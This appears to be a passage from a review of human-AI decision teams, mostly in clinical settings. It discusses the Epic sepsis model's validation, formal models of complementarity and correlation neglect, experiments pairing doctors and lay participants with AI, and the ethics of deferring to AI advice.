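A nurse could not have discovered this at the bedside. She would notice false alarms and might start to ignore them, but a missed case produces no alert. Even if she later saw a patient develop sepsis without one, she could learn little from a single case about how often the model failed. Epic knew how it had built and tested the model, and each hospital had records of its own patients' outcomes. Someone had to compare the model's scores with the outcomes of thousands of patients to find out how well it worked in a given hospital. The model was a form of logistic regression, like the one the Dutch police used, so the main obstacles were limited disclosure and a lack of independent testing.

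Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that administrators at customer hospitals could see the model's formula and inputs. The point about tuning has some merit, since a different threshold would change the balance between false alarms and missed cases. But changing the threshold cannot improve the score of 0.63, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all possible thresholds. Nor can a nurse learn from the formula how often the alerts on her ward are wrong.

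Epic later revised the model. In October 2022 the medical news outlet STAT reported that the company was changing the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and was advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. One concern about the original version was that it used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a high score may partly reflect that suspicion instead of confirming it.

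In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the original version for this problem, again with Michigan patients. When they excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the model did little better than guessing. Neither Michigan study shows how well the revised model works. Training it separately at each hospital may improve it, but it also makes good results at one hospital weaker evidence about the version used at another.

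### Comparing the four situations

The cases differ most in whether the people involved could tell they were missing something. All four raise concerns about trust, skill, accountability and oversight, so which concern each case shows most clearly is a matter of judgement.

| Situation | Documented case | Where the missing knowledge sits | Can the team notice the gap? | Ethical concern most exposed |
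|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system may know more but cannot show why | Radiologists using three diagnostic tools | In the model, which gives an answer without reasons | Yes, when the tool and the doctor disagree, but the doctor may lack the time or evidence to find out who is right | Trust: how far to rely on an answer without reasons |
| Experts know what the system lacks | AI agents working on two unpublished research questions | In the experience of people who have done similar research | Yes, if such an expert reviews the work; otherwise it may look finished | Skill: whether enough people will still be able to judge the work |
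| A go-between holds the knowledge | Intelligence officers handling crime predictions for Dutch police managers | Split between data scientists, managers and the intelligence officers, who alone know what they changed | The go-between can, but the manager may not | Accountability: whose judgement led to the decision |
| Nobody at the point of use knows how well the system works | The original Epic sepsis model | Split between the vendor's information about the model and the hospital's records of outcomes | Rarely from single cases; someone has to compare scores with outcomes for many patients | Oversight: how staff can supervise a system whose error rate they do not know |

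## When does unequal knowledge improve a joint decision, and when does it make it worse?

A sepsis alert or a circled spot on a scan gives a doctor information, but whether she decides better depends on how much of it is new to her and how well she combines it with what she already knew. Two mathematical models published in 2026 make this idea precise and show how a system that supplies real information can still fail to help its user or leave her worse off.

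### What counts as an improvement

A test for complementarity needs three average losses: L_H for the human, L_AI for the AI and L_HAI for the team. A loss measures how far a decision falls short of the right one. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, gives the usual definition:

min{L_H, L_AI} − L_HAI > 0

A team achieves complementarity when its loss is lower than both the human's alone and the AI's alone. Suppose a doctor's average loss is 0.20 when she works alone and 0.15 when she has an AI's advice. The advice has helped her, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls augmentation. But if the AI's loss is 0.10 when it works alone, the team has not achieved complementarity. A hospital that only compares doctors with and without the AI will not detect this shortfall.

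Ferrario also proposes a stricter test, which compares the team with the better of the two answers in each case. Suppose the doctor's losses on two patients are 0.1 and 0.5, and the AI's are 0.5 and 0.1. Each averages 0.3. A team that follows the right member each time averages 0.1, which passes the usual test but only ties on the stricter one. A team that only chooses between its members' answers can at best tie on the stricter test. The usual test is more useful for deciding whether to form a team, since no real team knows in advance which member is right about each patient.

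### What the AI adds to what the person knows

An AI's accuracy does not tell a hospital how much it will help a particular doctor. Amin and colleagues therefore start from the value of information, v, which is the amount by which a signal would lower the loss of someone who used it perfectly. If H is the human's information and A is the AI's, the marginal value of the AI to that human is:

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

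The value an AI adds to a joint decision is the value of the AI's and the human's information together minus the value of the human's information alone. An AI that has learned to read X-rays from the same evidence an expert uses may therefore help a novice a lot and the expert hardly at all.

Conversely, two signals that are nearly worthless separately can be valuable together. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects 0.1% of people. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. Among a million people, 1,000 have the disease. The doctor flags 700 of them and 9,990 of the 999,000 healthy people, so a person she flags has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease (700 out of 10,690). The chance is the same for a person the AI flags.

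Now suppose the two make their errors independently. Then 490 of the sick people will get flags from both, but only about 100 of the healthy ones will, so two flags mean an 83.1% chance of disease. If the treatment is risky enough that doctors give it only when the chance of disease is above 50%, neither flag alone would change any decision, but the two together would. If a missed patient and an unnecessary treatment count as equally bad, errors would fall from 1,000 to about 610 per million people. Of these, 510 would be missed patients who did not get both flags.

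The result depends heavily on whether the AI's flag is independent of the doctor's judgment. If the AI used exactly the same evidence as the doctor and always flagged the same people, its flag would add nothing and the chance of disease would stay at 6.5%. A doctor who assumed the two were independent would put the chance at 83.1%.

The example also shows why averaging two opinions can waste information, since the average of 6.5% and 6.5% is still 6.5%. Ferrario proves that on yes-or-no questions, under most common measures of loss, a team cannot pass the stricter test if its probability always lies between its members' probabilities. If the patient has the disease, the higher probability is already better than anything between the two, and if she does not, the lower one is. To do better, the team must be able to become more confident than either member, as the two flags allow. This problem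 does not arise with quantities such as house prices, because the truth may lie between the two estimates.

So far this assumes that the doctor uses both signals perfectly. Amin and colleagues prove that when she does not, her actual gain from the AI is:

L_H − L_HAI = v(A | H) − penalty for misuse

The theorem covers squared error and several other common losses. With squared error, the penalty is the average squared difference between her estimate and the best estimate possible from the same two signals. The AI makes her worse off whenever this penalty exceeds the AI's marginal value.

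Researchers can estimate how much of the available information people use in their decisions. In an experiment analysed in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), the AI's predictions captured about 65% of the value that could be extracted from the available information, and people's unaided decisions captured about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions captured about 30%, which was still less than half as much as the predictions alone.

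### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues then study one kind of misuse in detail. They imagine the evidence about a case as a pool of separate cues. The human sees some of them, the AI sees some, and a few may be the same. The overlap, written λ, is then a simple fraction:

λ = cues that both have / all the AI's cues

Correlation neglect means treating the two sources as independent when they rely partly on the same cues. The radiologist in the earlier pneumonia example would make this mistake if she lowered the classifier's 70% to 44% because of a normal blood count that the classifier had already used. Amin and colleagues cite evidence of correlation neglect from experiments on beliefs and investment decisions, and from the X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues.

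An example shows how much the mistake can increase error. A doctor wants to estimate the severity of a patient's illness on a numerical scale, and her loss is the squared error of her estimate. Each source of information has a precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. In this example, general knowledge about such patients has a precision of 1, the doctor's own evidence 4 and the AI's evidence 1. These values would fit a doctor with 20 equally informative cues and an AI with 5.

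The doctor's loss alone is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.200, and the AI's is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.500. If she uses the AI but ignores the overlap, her loss is:

(T + 2λτ_A) / T²

Here τ_A is the AI's precision and T is the sum of all three precisions, which is 6. If she and the AI have one of its five cues in common, λ is 0.2 and her loss falls to 6.4/36 = 0.178. If they have four in common, λ is 0.8 and her loss rises to 7.6/36 = 0.211, so she would have done better without the AI, even though it is just as accurate as in the first case.

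At λ = 0.8, perfect use of the AI's estimate would have given a loss of 0.198. The AI could therefore reduce her loss by only about 0.002, while misusing its estimate adds 0.013 to it. She gives the estimate a weight of 0.167 in her final answer, but the ideal weight is 0.047. At λ = 0.2 the ideal weight is 0.143, so the same weighting does little harm.

She is unlikely to notice the problem because, on her mistaken assumption, her expected loss has fallen from 0.200 to 0.167. She therefore feels more confident, although her estimates have got worse. As with the sepsis model, someone would have to compare many of her estimates with the true values to discover this.

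The doctor and the AI could get the loss below 0.198, a figure that assumes she sees only the AI's overall estimate. If the AI told her which of its five cues was new to her and what that cue showed, she could add it to her own 20 and reach a loss of 0.192. As in the simulation by Rastogi and colleagues, a team can do better when its members share the facts behind their estimates.

The table adds two cases with a stronger AI. All the figures come from putting numbers into the model's formulas, and nobody has measured them in a real team.

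| Overlap (λ) | AI's precision | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI, ignoring the overlap | Human with AI, ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.178 | 0.177 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.211 | 0.198 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.184 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.172 |

### When the model favours the human, the team or the AI

If the doctor used the AI perfectly, adding it could never hurt. Its value to her would rise with its accuracy and fall with her own expertise and with the overlap between her information and the AI's. Correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping information as if it were independent, changes this. The best arrangement then depends on the overlap and on how strong the AI is.

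When the human already knows less than half of the AI's information, even a weak AI improves her decisions. The team is then the best choice until the AI is so much stronger than she is that the harm from her double-counting outweighs the benefit of her own evidence. With the precisions above and λ = 0.2, this happens only when the AI's precision passes about 12.9, more than three times hers.

With more overlap, a weak AI does harm. At λ = 0.8 the doctor should work alone if the AI's precision is below 3. The team is best between 3 and about 4.36, and above that the AI should work alone. If λ is above 0.9, the team is never the best choice. The doctor should decide alone until the AI's precision overtakes her own, and then the AI should. The 0.9 applies only to these precisions, and in general the limit is:

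½ + τ_H / (2(τ_0 + τ_H))

where τ_H is the human's precision and τ_0 is the precision of general knowledge.

A hospital should therefore worry most about a mediocre tool that uses the same evidence as its doctors. Such a tool may seem harmless because its output is usually close to the doctor's own opinion, but for the same reason she may mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, but in their model this holds only if the AI can reach enough of the evidence. They let some cues be permanently out of its reach, such as things a doctor notices in the room, which limits the AI's precision. Suppose the doctor has 40 cues, the AI can reach only 30, and 6 are common to both, which makes λ 0.2. If each cue has a precision of 0.1, the doctor's precision is 4 and the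 AI's can never exceed 3, far below the 12.9 it would need to replace the team.

Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap is mostly a property of the field and changes little as AI improves. Their proof assumes that a better AI picks up more cues at random from a fixed pool. But developers do not choose data at random, and a new kind of input can change the pool. For example, if a classifier that reads only images gains access to clinical histories, it may become more accurate, and its information may also overlap more with what the doctor knows.

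### How distrust can cancel double-counting

The doctor in the worked case knows exactly how accurate the AI is and gives its evidence full weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, drops this assumption. Its model of yes-or-no decisions adds a trust parameter, which multiplies the weight a person gives to the AI's evidence. A value of 1 means no discount, and lower values mean distrust.

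Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. The AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they estimate the trust parameter at only 0.285. People using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o would have done alone, while the smaller model was at the boundary between helping the team and making the person unnecessary. In a simulation, setting trust at the right level raised accuracy by about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and made almost no difference with Llama.

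The model does not support a general rule that people should trust AI more. Someone who double-counts shared evidence and also discounts the AI makes two errors in opposite directions. In the worked case with λ = 0.8, if the doctor ignores the overlap but also treats the AI's precision as a quarter of its true value, her loss is 0.198, almost exactly the ideal. At λ = 0.2, the same distrust raises her loss from 0.178 to 0.187. Training doctors to trust the tool fully would therefore help at λ = 0.2 but do harm at λ = 0.8, unless it also taught them about the overlap.

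ChatBench provides little evidence on correlation neglect. The overlap between people's knowledge and the AI's was fairly small, so Kong and colleagues could not estimate well how far people allowed for it. The low figure for trust also depends on the assumption that the AI passes on everything it knows. Any information lost in the chat would appear in the model as distrust. GPT-4o's knowledge overlapped less with people's than Llama's did on the same kind of questions, which suggests that overlap depends on the AI system as well as the field.

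### When nobody knows how good the AI is

A person may also not know how accurate the AI is. In an afternoon, a scientist can get a language model's forecasts for hundreds of experiments, but she has to run the experiments to learn how good the forecasts are. Until then, she can only compare them with her own. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when someone in this position can be sure of benefiting from the AI.

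In their model, the person knows how accurate her own forecasts are and how closely the AI's forecasts correlate with hers. She does not know how closely the AI's forecasts correlate with the truth, though she may be willing to assume some minimum. She has a guaranteed gain if some rule for using the AI beats her own best forecast under every possibility she considers plausible. This is a weaker goal than complementarity because it compares the team only with the human.

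If she knew the AI's accuracy exactly, any useful information beyond her own would be enough for a gain. Without that knowledge, the answer depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. A gain is guaranteed if the AI's forecasts have at least some positive relationship with the truth and its errors are uncorrelated with hers or tend to go in the opposite direction. If their errors may be positively correlated, a rule that adds some of the AI's forecast to her own guarantees a gain only if:

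γ < δ × Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H)

In this formula, θ is the truth and φ_H is the human's forecast, scaled to be as accurate as possible. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. δ is the lowest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth that the human considers plausible, and γ is the highest plausible covariance between her errors and the AI's. The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in outcomes that her forecasts don't explain. This share is small for a good forecaster, so the guarantee holds only if her errors overlap very little with the AI's.

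In the model, this condition holds exactly when the AI's forecasts covary more with outcomes than with her forecasts. Suppose outcomes have a variance of 1, her forecasts explain half of it, and the AI's forecasts have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.3 with hers. If she knows that the AI's forecasts have a covariance of at least 0.4 with outcomes, she can lower her loss of 0.5 by at least (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01. If that covariance might be as low as 0.2, adding any fraction of the AI's forecast to hers might increase her loss.

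An AI that usually agrees with an expert therefore has to meet a higher standard of accuracy before she can safely rely on it for anything beyond her own judgment, even though its agreement may seem reassuring. Byun and Wilder find a similar pattern in decisions about whether to invest in a project, where the safe rule overrides the expert only if every plausible scenario supports doing so. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a related limit for classification tasks. In its simplified model, no method of combining the members' confidence can make the team outperform both of them once their errors are correlated enough.

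### Do people and language models make the same mistakes?

Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model errors on two sets of forecasts. For the first, they used GPT-5 and ForecastBench, which supplied 7,383 human forecasts on 181 questions from prediction markets and regularly updated statistics. For the second, they used the smaller GPT-5-mini and forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Human and model errors tended to rise and fall together in both sets, with correlations of 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the survey experiments, where 1 is the maximum.

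The 0.963 correlation may be too high. The human forecasts on ForecastBench had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice the 0.25 that would come from answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. The language model's error was 0.451, and telling it to make a deliberately unreasonable forecast cut this to 0.216. Something about the questions or the scoring seems unusual, and if it affected both sets of forecasts, it could have made their errors look more alike than they were. The survey experiments are therefore the better evidence, and they show a much weaker correlation.

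Byun and Wilder also tried to make the model's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. For example, they told it to predict and correct human errors, to reason differently from a human forecaster, or to work without background information. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of instructions and datasets, falling from 0.216 to −0.338 when they told the model to go against typical forecasters on the survey experiments.

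In that one success, the instruction made the model less accurate, raising its average squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but also made it a slightly better partner. The best forecast from human judgement alone had an error of 0.00524. Combining human judgement with the ordinary model reduced the error to 0.00510, and combining it with the contrarian model reduced it to 0.00490. The improvement is small and comes from only 43 experiments, but it illustrates why the most accurate AI system may not be the most useful adviser. Byun and Wilder, like Amin and colleagues, suggest that developers should train systems to supply what people lack.

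The relationship between human and AI errors on one topic may not hold on another. Byun and Wilder fitted a rule for combining forecasts on some topics and applied it to a different one. Sometimes the rule worked well, but on survey experiments about attitudes to immigration, its error was about six times as large as that of a rule fitted to that topic. A hospital that wanted to use this approach would probably have to repeat the measurement for each kind of case.

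### What the models leave out

In the first model, the doctor knows how accurate the AI is but ignores the overlap. In the second, the forecaster knows how the AI's forecasts relate to hers but not how accurate they are. A real professional may be unsure of both, and may also misjudge her own accuracy.

Both models also compare the team with a person who makes the best possible use of her own evidence, but real people often do not. In the survey experiments, rescaling the human forecasts to fit the outcomes cut their error from 0.0104 to 0.0052. Adding the ordinary language model to the rescaled forecasts reduced the error only to 0.0051. An organisation may therefore improve its decisions more by giving its experts feedback on their past estimates than by giving them an AI.

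Both models end when the person combines the AI's message with the information she already has. They leave out any checking she does in response to the message, and the time it takes. When the chest radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed checked an area that a tool had circled, they could find evidence that neither they nor the tool had used before. Such checks could make a tool valuable even when the overlap is high. Both models also treat the person's knowledge as fixed, although she might learn from the AI's mistakes or lose skill by relying on it.

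Finally, both models measure a team's performance by its average loss or payoff. A system that spreads its errors evenly can have the same average as one that makes most of its errors on a single group of patients. When a model favours the AI alone, the AI's average loss is lower than that of the alternatives. That result does not show whether the patients would accept the arrangement, or whether anyone could explain a wrong decision to them.

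## What happens in experiments when experts work with AI?

On average, people in experiments perform better with an AI's help than without it, but worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare experiments with different scoring, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. The teams scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be about 6 points and 2 points.

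The participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks online). An average over such different groups is a useful starting point but cannot show how well a particular kind of expert works with AI.

### Which teams beat their better member

The team's performance depended largely on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the team fell 0.54 short of the AI. One study in the review shows this difference clearly because it used the same procedure for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

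Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, experts should make better partners than novices, but mainly on tasks where they still outperform the AI.

The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, teams fell 0.27 short of their better member. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they beat it by 0.19. That gain comes from only 34 results and might be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Teams may do better at creation tasks because these mix parts that need insight with routine parts that an AI can do well. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts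 of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search the literature, select 420 papers and extract 1,955 results. People again did better with AI than without it, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the team did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone, by 0.35. This shortfall persisted with more capable AI, perhaps because a stronger AI is also harder for a team to beat.

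Two other findings are relevant to experts. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, and human-AI teams came closer to outperforming their better member when they divided the work. Neither finding shows cause and effect, since the experiments differed in many other ways. The agents may have missed papers or miscopied numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The update therefore supports the original result but is not a fully independent confirmation.

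### Lay participants

Hemmer and colleagues ran two online experiments to test their two sources of complementarity. In both, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then adjusted the AI's answer if they thought it necessary.

The first experiment tested information asymmetry by having 101 people estimate the prices of 15 houses from a dataset with an average price of about $703,000. The AI used each house's location, size and number of rooms. Some participants saw only these facts, while others also saw a photograph that the AI did not have. The AI's average error was $163,000. Without the photograph, people's average error was $251,000 alone and $160,000 with the AI, which was not significantly better than the AI alone. With the photograph, their average error was $201,000 alone and $148,000 with the AI, which was clearly better than either the people or the AI alone.

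The photograph therefore helped, but the teams got only part of the possible benefit. Choosing the closer of the two estimates for every house would have cut the AI's error by about $62,000. The participants cut it by about $15,000 because they improved some of the AI's estimates but made others worse.

In the second experiment, 144 people classified 15 distorted images of objects such as dogs and cars. They worked with one of two AIs, each of which got four of the 15 images wrong. One was an ordinary classifier. The researchers had trained the other to do well on images that people find difficult, so it tended to make mistakes on images that people find easy. People alone were wrong about 30% of the time, compared with 25% when they worked with the ordinary AI and 15% when they worked with the other.

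Hemmer and colleagues chose the 15 images so that the two AIs would be equally accurate on them, but on the full set of test images, the specially trained AI was wrong 34% of the time and the ordinary one 27%. The experiment is good evidence that a team gains when its members make different mistakes, but it does not show that a developer can train an AI to make different mistakes from its human teammates without making it less accurate overall.

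*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearer successes. In a classroom, 69 participants played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop without knowing future demand. Each was to play three games, with a different kind of help each time. In one, participants saw the order recommended by a standard stock-control algorithm. In another, they also saw a language model's recommendation and its reasons. In the third, the language model placed the orders, and participants could advise it every four periods.

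Participants who saw recommendations from both the algorithm and the language model scored 0.534 on a scale where higher means more profit. Those who saw only the algorithm's recommendation scored 0.466, and the language model using the algorithm without a person scored 0.482. The researchers compared results game by game and estimated that the team did about 10% better than the better single party. People seem to have helped by noticing things the model sometimes missed. In one game, some shipments never arrived but still counted as stock on its way, and participants ordered more than the model recommended.

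Average scores could rise without anyone benefiting from teamwork, if weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it. Nobody played the same game both with and without the model's recommendation, so Baek and colleagues could not measure each person's gain directly and compared the distributions of scores instead. Suppose 75% of people would score below some mark if they used the better of their own play and the model's, but only 15% score below it when they work with the model. Then teamwork must have lifted at least 60% past that mark. By this method, at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the game, did better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone.

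The result has limits. The "human alone" score came from people who already had an algorithm's advice, and the estimated average gain per person was clearly positive in only one of the three games. When participants could only give the model occasional advice, the score was 0.464, no better than the model's score without them. The same people and model could therefore succeed or fail as a team depending on who placed the orders.

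Most of these experiments pair one person with one system, but Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, studied 215 people in 81 teams. Each person knew only some of the relevant facts, and the best option became clear only when the team pooled them. Teams decided more accurately when they had a ChatGPT-based member with all the facts. When the AI had only some of them, the teams did no better than teams without AI, partly because they mistrusted it and made poor use of its information. Most workplaces are closer to the second arrangement, since an AI rarely has all the information its human colleagues have.

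### Radiologists with a classifier

In an X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested an idea similar to that of the house-price study, this time with professionals. The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the classifier's predictions did not help them on average.

That average combines gains with losses. The classifier's predictions tended to help when they were close to 0% or 100% and to do harm when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with those of an ideal reasoner with the same information. The radiologists gave the classifier too little weight relative to their own evidence. They also ignored the overlap between its prediction and what they had seen in the image, an error called correlation neglect.

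Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. This supports the separate roles recommended by Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and Topol.

Lay participants used an AI's house price estimates better than radiologists used a classifier's probabilities, and a difference in procedure may partly explain this. The lay participants adjusted the AI's estimate, so doing nothing meant accepting it. The radiologists had to produce their own probability and decide how far the classifier should move it. The lay participants were also much less accurate than their AI, which left more room for its advice to help them.

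### Doctors with language models

In a randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only the usual sources.

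The doctors may have got less from the model because they had to work out how to question it, while the researchers wrote the instructions for its solo runs. The benefit was clearer in a later trial. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors what they would do next for patients in written cases, where several answers might be reasonable. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The assisted doctors' scores did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 alone.

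Changing how doctors and AI work together may help with diagnosis too. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which the doctor and the AI each assessed a case, and the AI then explained where they agreed and disagreed. Among 70 clinicians, average accuracy was 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when the clinician gave the first opinion and 85% when the AI did. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either team score.

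In these trials, using a language model sometimes improved doctors' performance, but doctors with the model did no better than the model alone. This may be partly because the trials used written cases. Someone had already examined the patient and chosen which facts to record, so the doctor and the model received the same information. In a clinic, a doctor can notice that a patient is short of breath or ask another question. The trials therefore tested reasoning from the same facts and left out much of what a doctor might add. They also used older models, and a newer one might score higher alone.

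### When doctors and AI disagree

An average score does not show where a team gained or lost. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examines individual decisions from seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The answers came from a real AI system in two of the studies and were simulated in the other five.

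Their method can be understood as simple accounting. A team gains on the AI when a doctor rightly overrules it and loses when she wrongly overrules it. It also gains or loses in the rarer cases where the doctor and the AI agree at first but she then changes her answer:

team's correct answers − AI's correct answers = (right overrulings − wrong overrulings) + (shared errors she corrects − shared correct answers she abandons)

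In the knee study, 12 radiologists rightly overruled the AI 202 times and wrongly overruled it 238 times, a net loss of 36 correct answers. When they and the AI had initially agreed, they corrected one wrong answer and abandoned 11 right ones, a net loss of 10 more. Out of 1,548 answers, the team got 46 fewer right than the AI alone.

Suppose a doctor always keeps her answer when the AI agrees with it. Campagner and colleagues prove that the doctor and AI together then outperform each of them alone if and only if the doctor is right more often than wrong when she overrules the AI, and the AI is right more often than wrong when she switches to its answer. The proof follows almost directly from counting the cases. A hospital can use the result to decide what to measure, but not to make its doctors better at choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

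The last two columns below show how often doctors made the right choice when exactly one team member was correct. These figures come from the paper's counts of individual decisions.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Team | Doctor right, AI wrong: kept her answer | Doctor wrong, AI right: switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI (simulated AI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart tracings (simulated AI) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
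| Risk of bleeding in the gut (simulated AI) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel (simulated AI) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis (simulated AI) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Spinal X-rays (real AI) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Bowel lesions (real AI) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

Doctors and AI together did better than either alone in the last three studies, the only ones where the doctors were at least as good as the AI. This fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. The largest gain, in the spinal study, is the least certain because it comes from seven orthopaedists and only 12 X-rays.

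Campagner and colleagues describe the other four results as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. Their counts suggest a different explanation, because doctors in those four studies lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Doctors who were right usually kept their answer when the AI was wrong, but those who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer less than half the time. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment also gave the AI too little weight.

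Both studies that used a real AI succeeded, compared with one of the five that used a simulated AI. Doctors may find it easier to judge a real system's mistakes, for example if they tend to occur on unusual images. But seven studies are too few to tell whether this explains the results or whether they reflect differences in the doctors, the tasks and the strength of the AI.

### What a short experiment can show

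In a laboratory experiment, unlike in a hospital, researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give everyone the same cases, and test the AI on its own. They usually choose cases with an agreed answer, so they can tell who was right. Experiments are therefore a good way to find out whether a particular kind of advice changes decisions on a particular kind of case.

These experiments are a weaker guide to what happens after months or years of working with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. This gave them little chance to learn when the AI is reliable. A professional who uses the same system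 every day might learn this, or might settle into a habit of accepting or ignoring its advice.

Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. On average, teams with this feedback beat their better member by 0.12, while teams without it did 0.17 worse than theirs. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is tentative. None of the studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies with published data on each decision and found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI over time, but only when they had useful signals about its performance.

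The choice of tasks limits the evidence too. To calculate whether a team beats both members, researchers need a task that the person and the AI can each complete alone. As Vaccaro and colleagues point out, this rules out work that neither could do without the other. Many experiments end with a single answer, whereas a doctor can order another test, ask a colleague or wait to see whether the patient improves. An experiment in which participants see one image and must answer immediately leaves out the checking that made circled spots useful to the chest radiologists.

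It is therefore hard to say whether laboratory results overstate or understate how well established professional teams perform. Experience could improve a team, but only if its members find out when they were wrong. A radiologist who dismisses a mark on a mammogram may not learn for years, if ever, whether it was cancer. An afternoon of test cases with the answers provided could teach her more about judging such marks than years of practice with a tool.

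## When should an expert defer to a system that may know more?

Suppose a radiologist sees nothing wrong on a scan, but a classifier flags a tumour. She has to decide what to do, even though she seldom learns whether she was right to dismiss the classifier's earlier flags. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) start from almost the same case in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. They find three conflicting answers in the literature: follow the system, overrule it, or ask another doctor.

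An expert defers, in the strong sense, when they adopt the system's answer in place of their own. A radiologist whose system flags a tumour could instead give the flag some weight without adopting it, or order another scan without believing there is a tumour. Some of the dispute about deference comes from treating these three responses as the same.

### Relying on a system without trusting it

Relying on a classifier means acting on its output, but trusting it usually involves more. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier observed that someone who trusts can be betrayed, whereas someone who merely relies on a thing can only be disappointed. Trust in this sense assumes that the other party has good will, or at least could be held accountable for letting down the person who trusts them.

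Mark Ryan applies the distinction to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020). A classifier has no good will and cannot answer for its mistakes. Ryan concludes that it can be reliable but not trustworthy, and that talk of trustworthy AI may draw attention away from the people responsible for it. Igoumenidis and Velonaki similarly hold, in their healthcare review *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* (2026), that trusting AI essentially means trusting the people who designed it and the people who use it.

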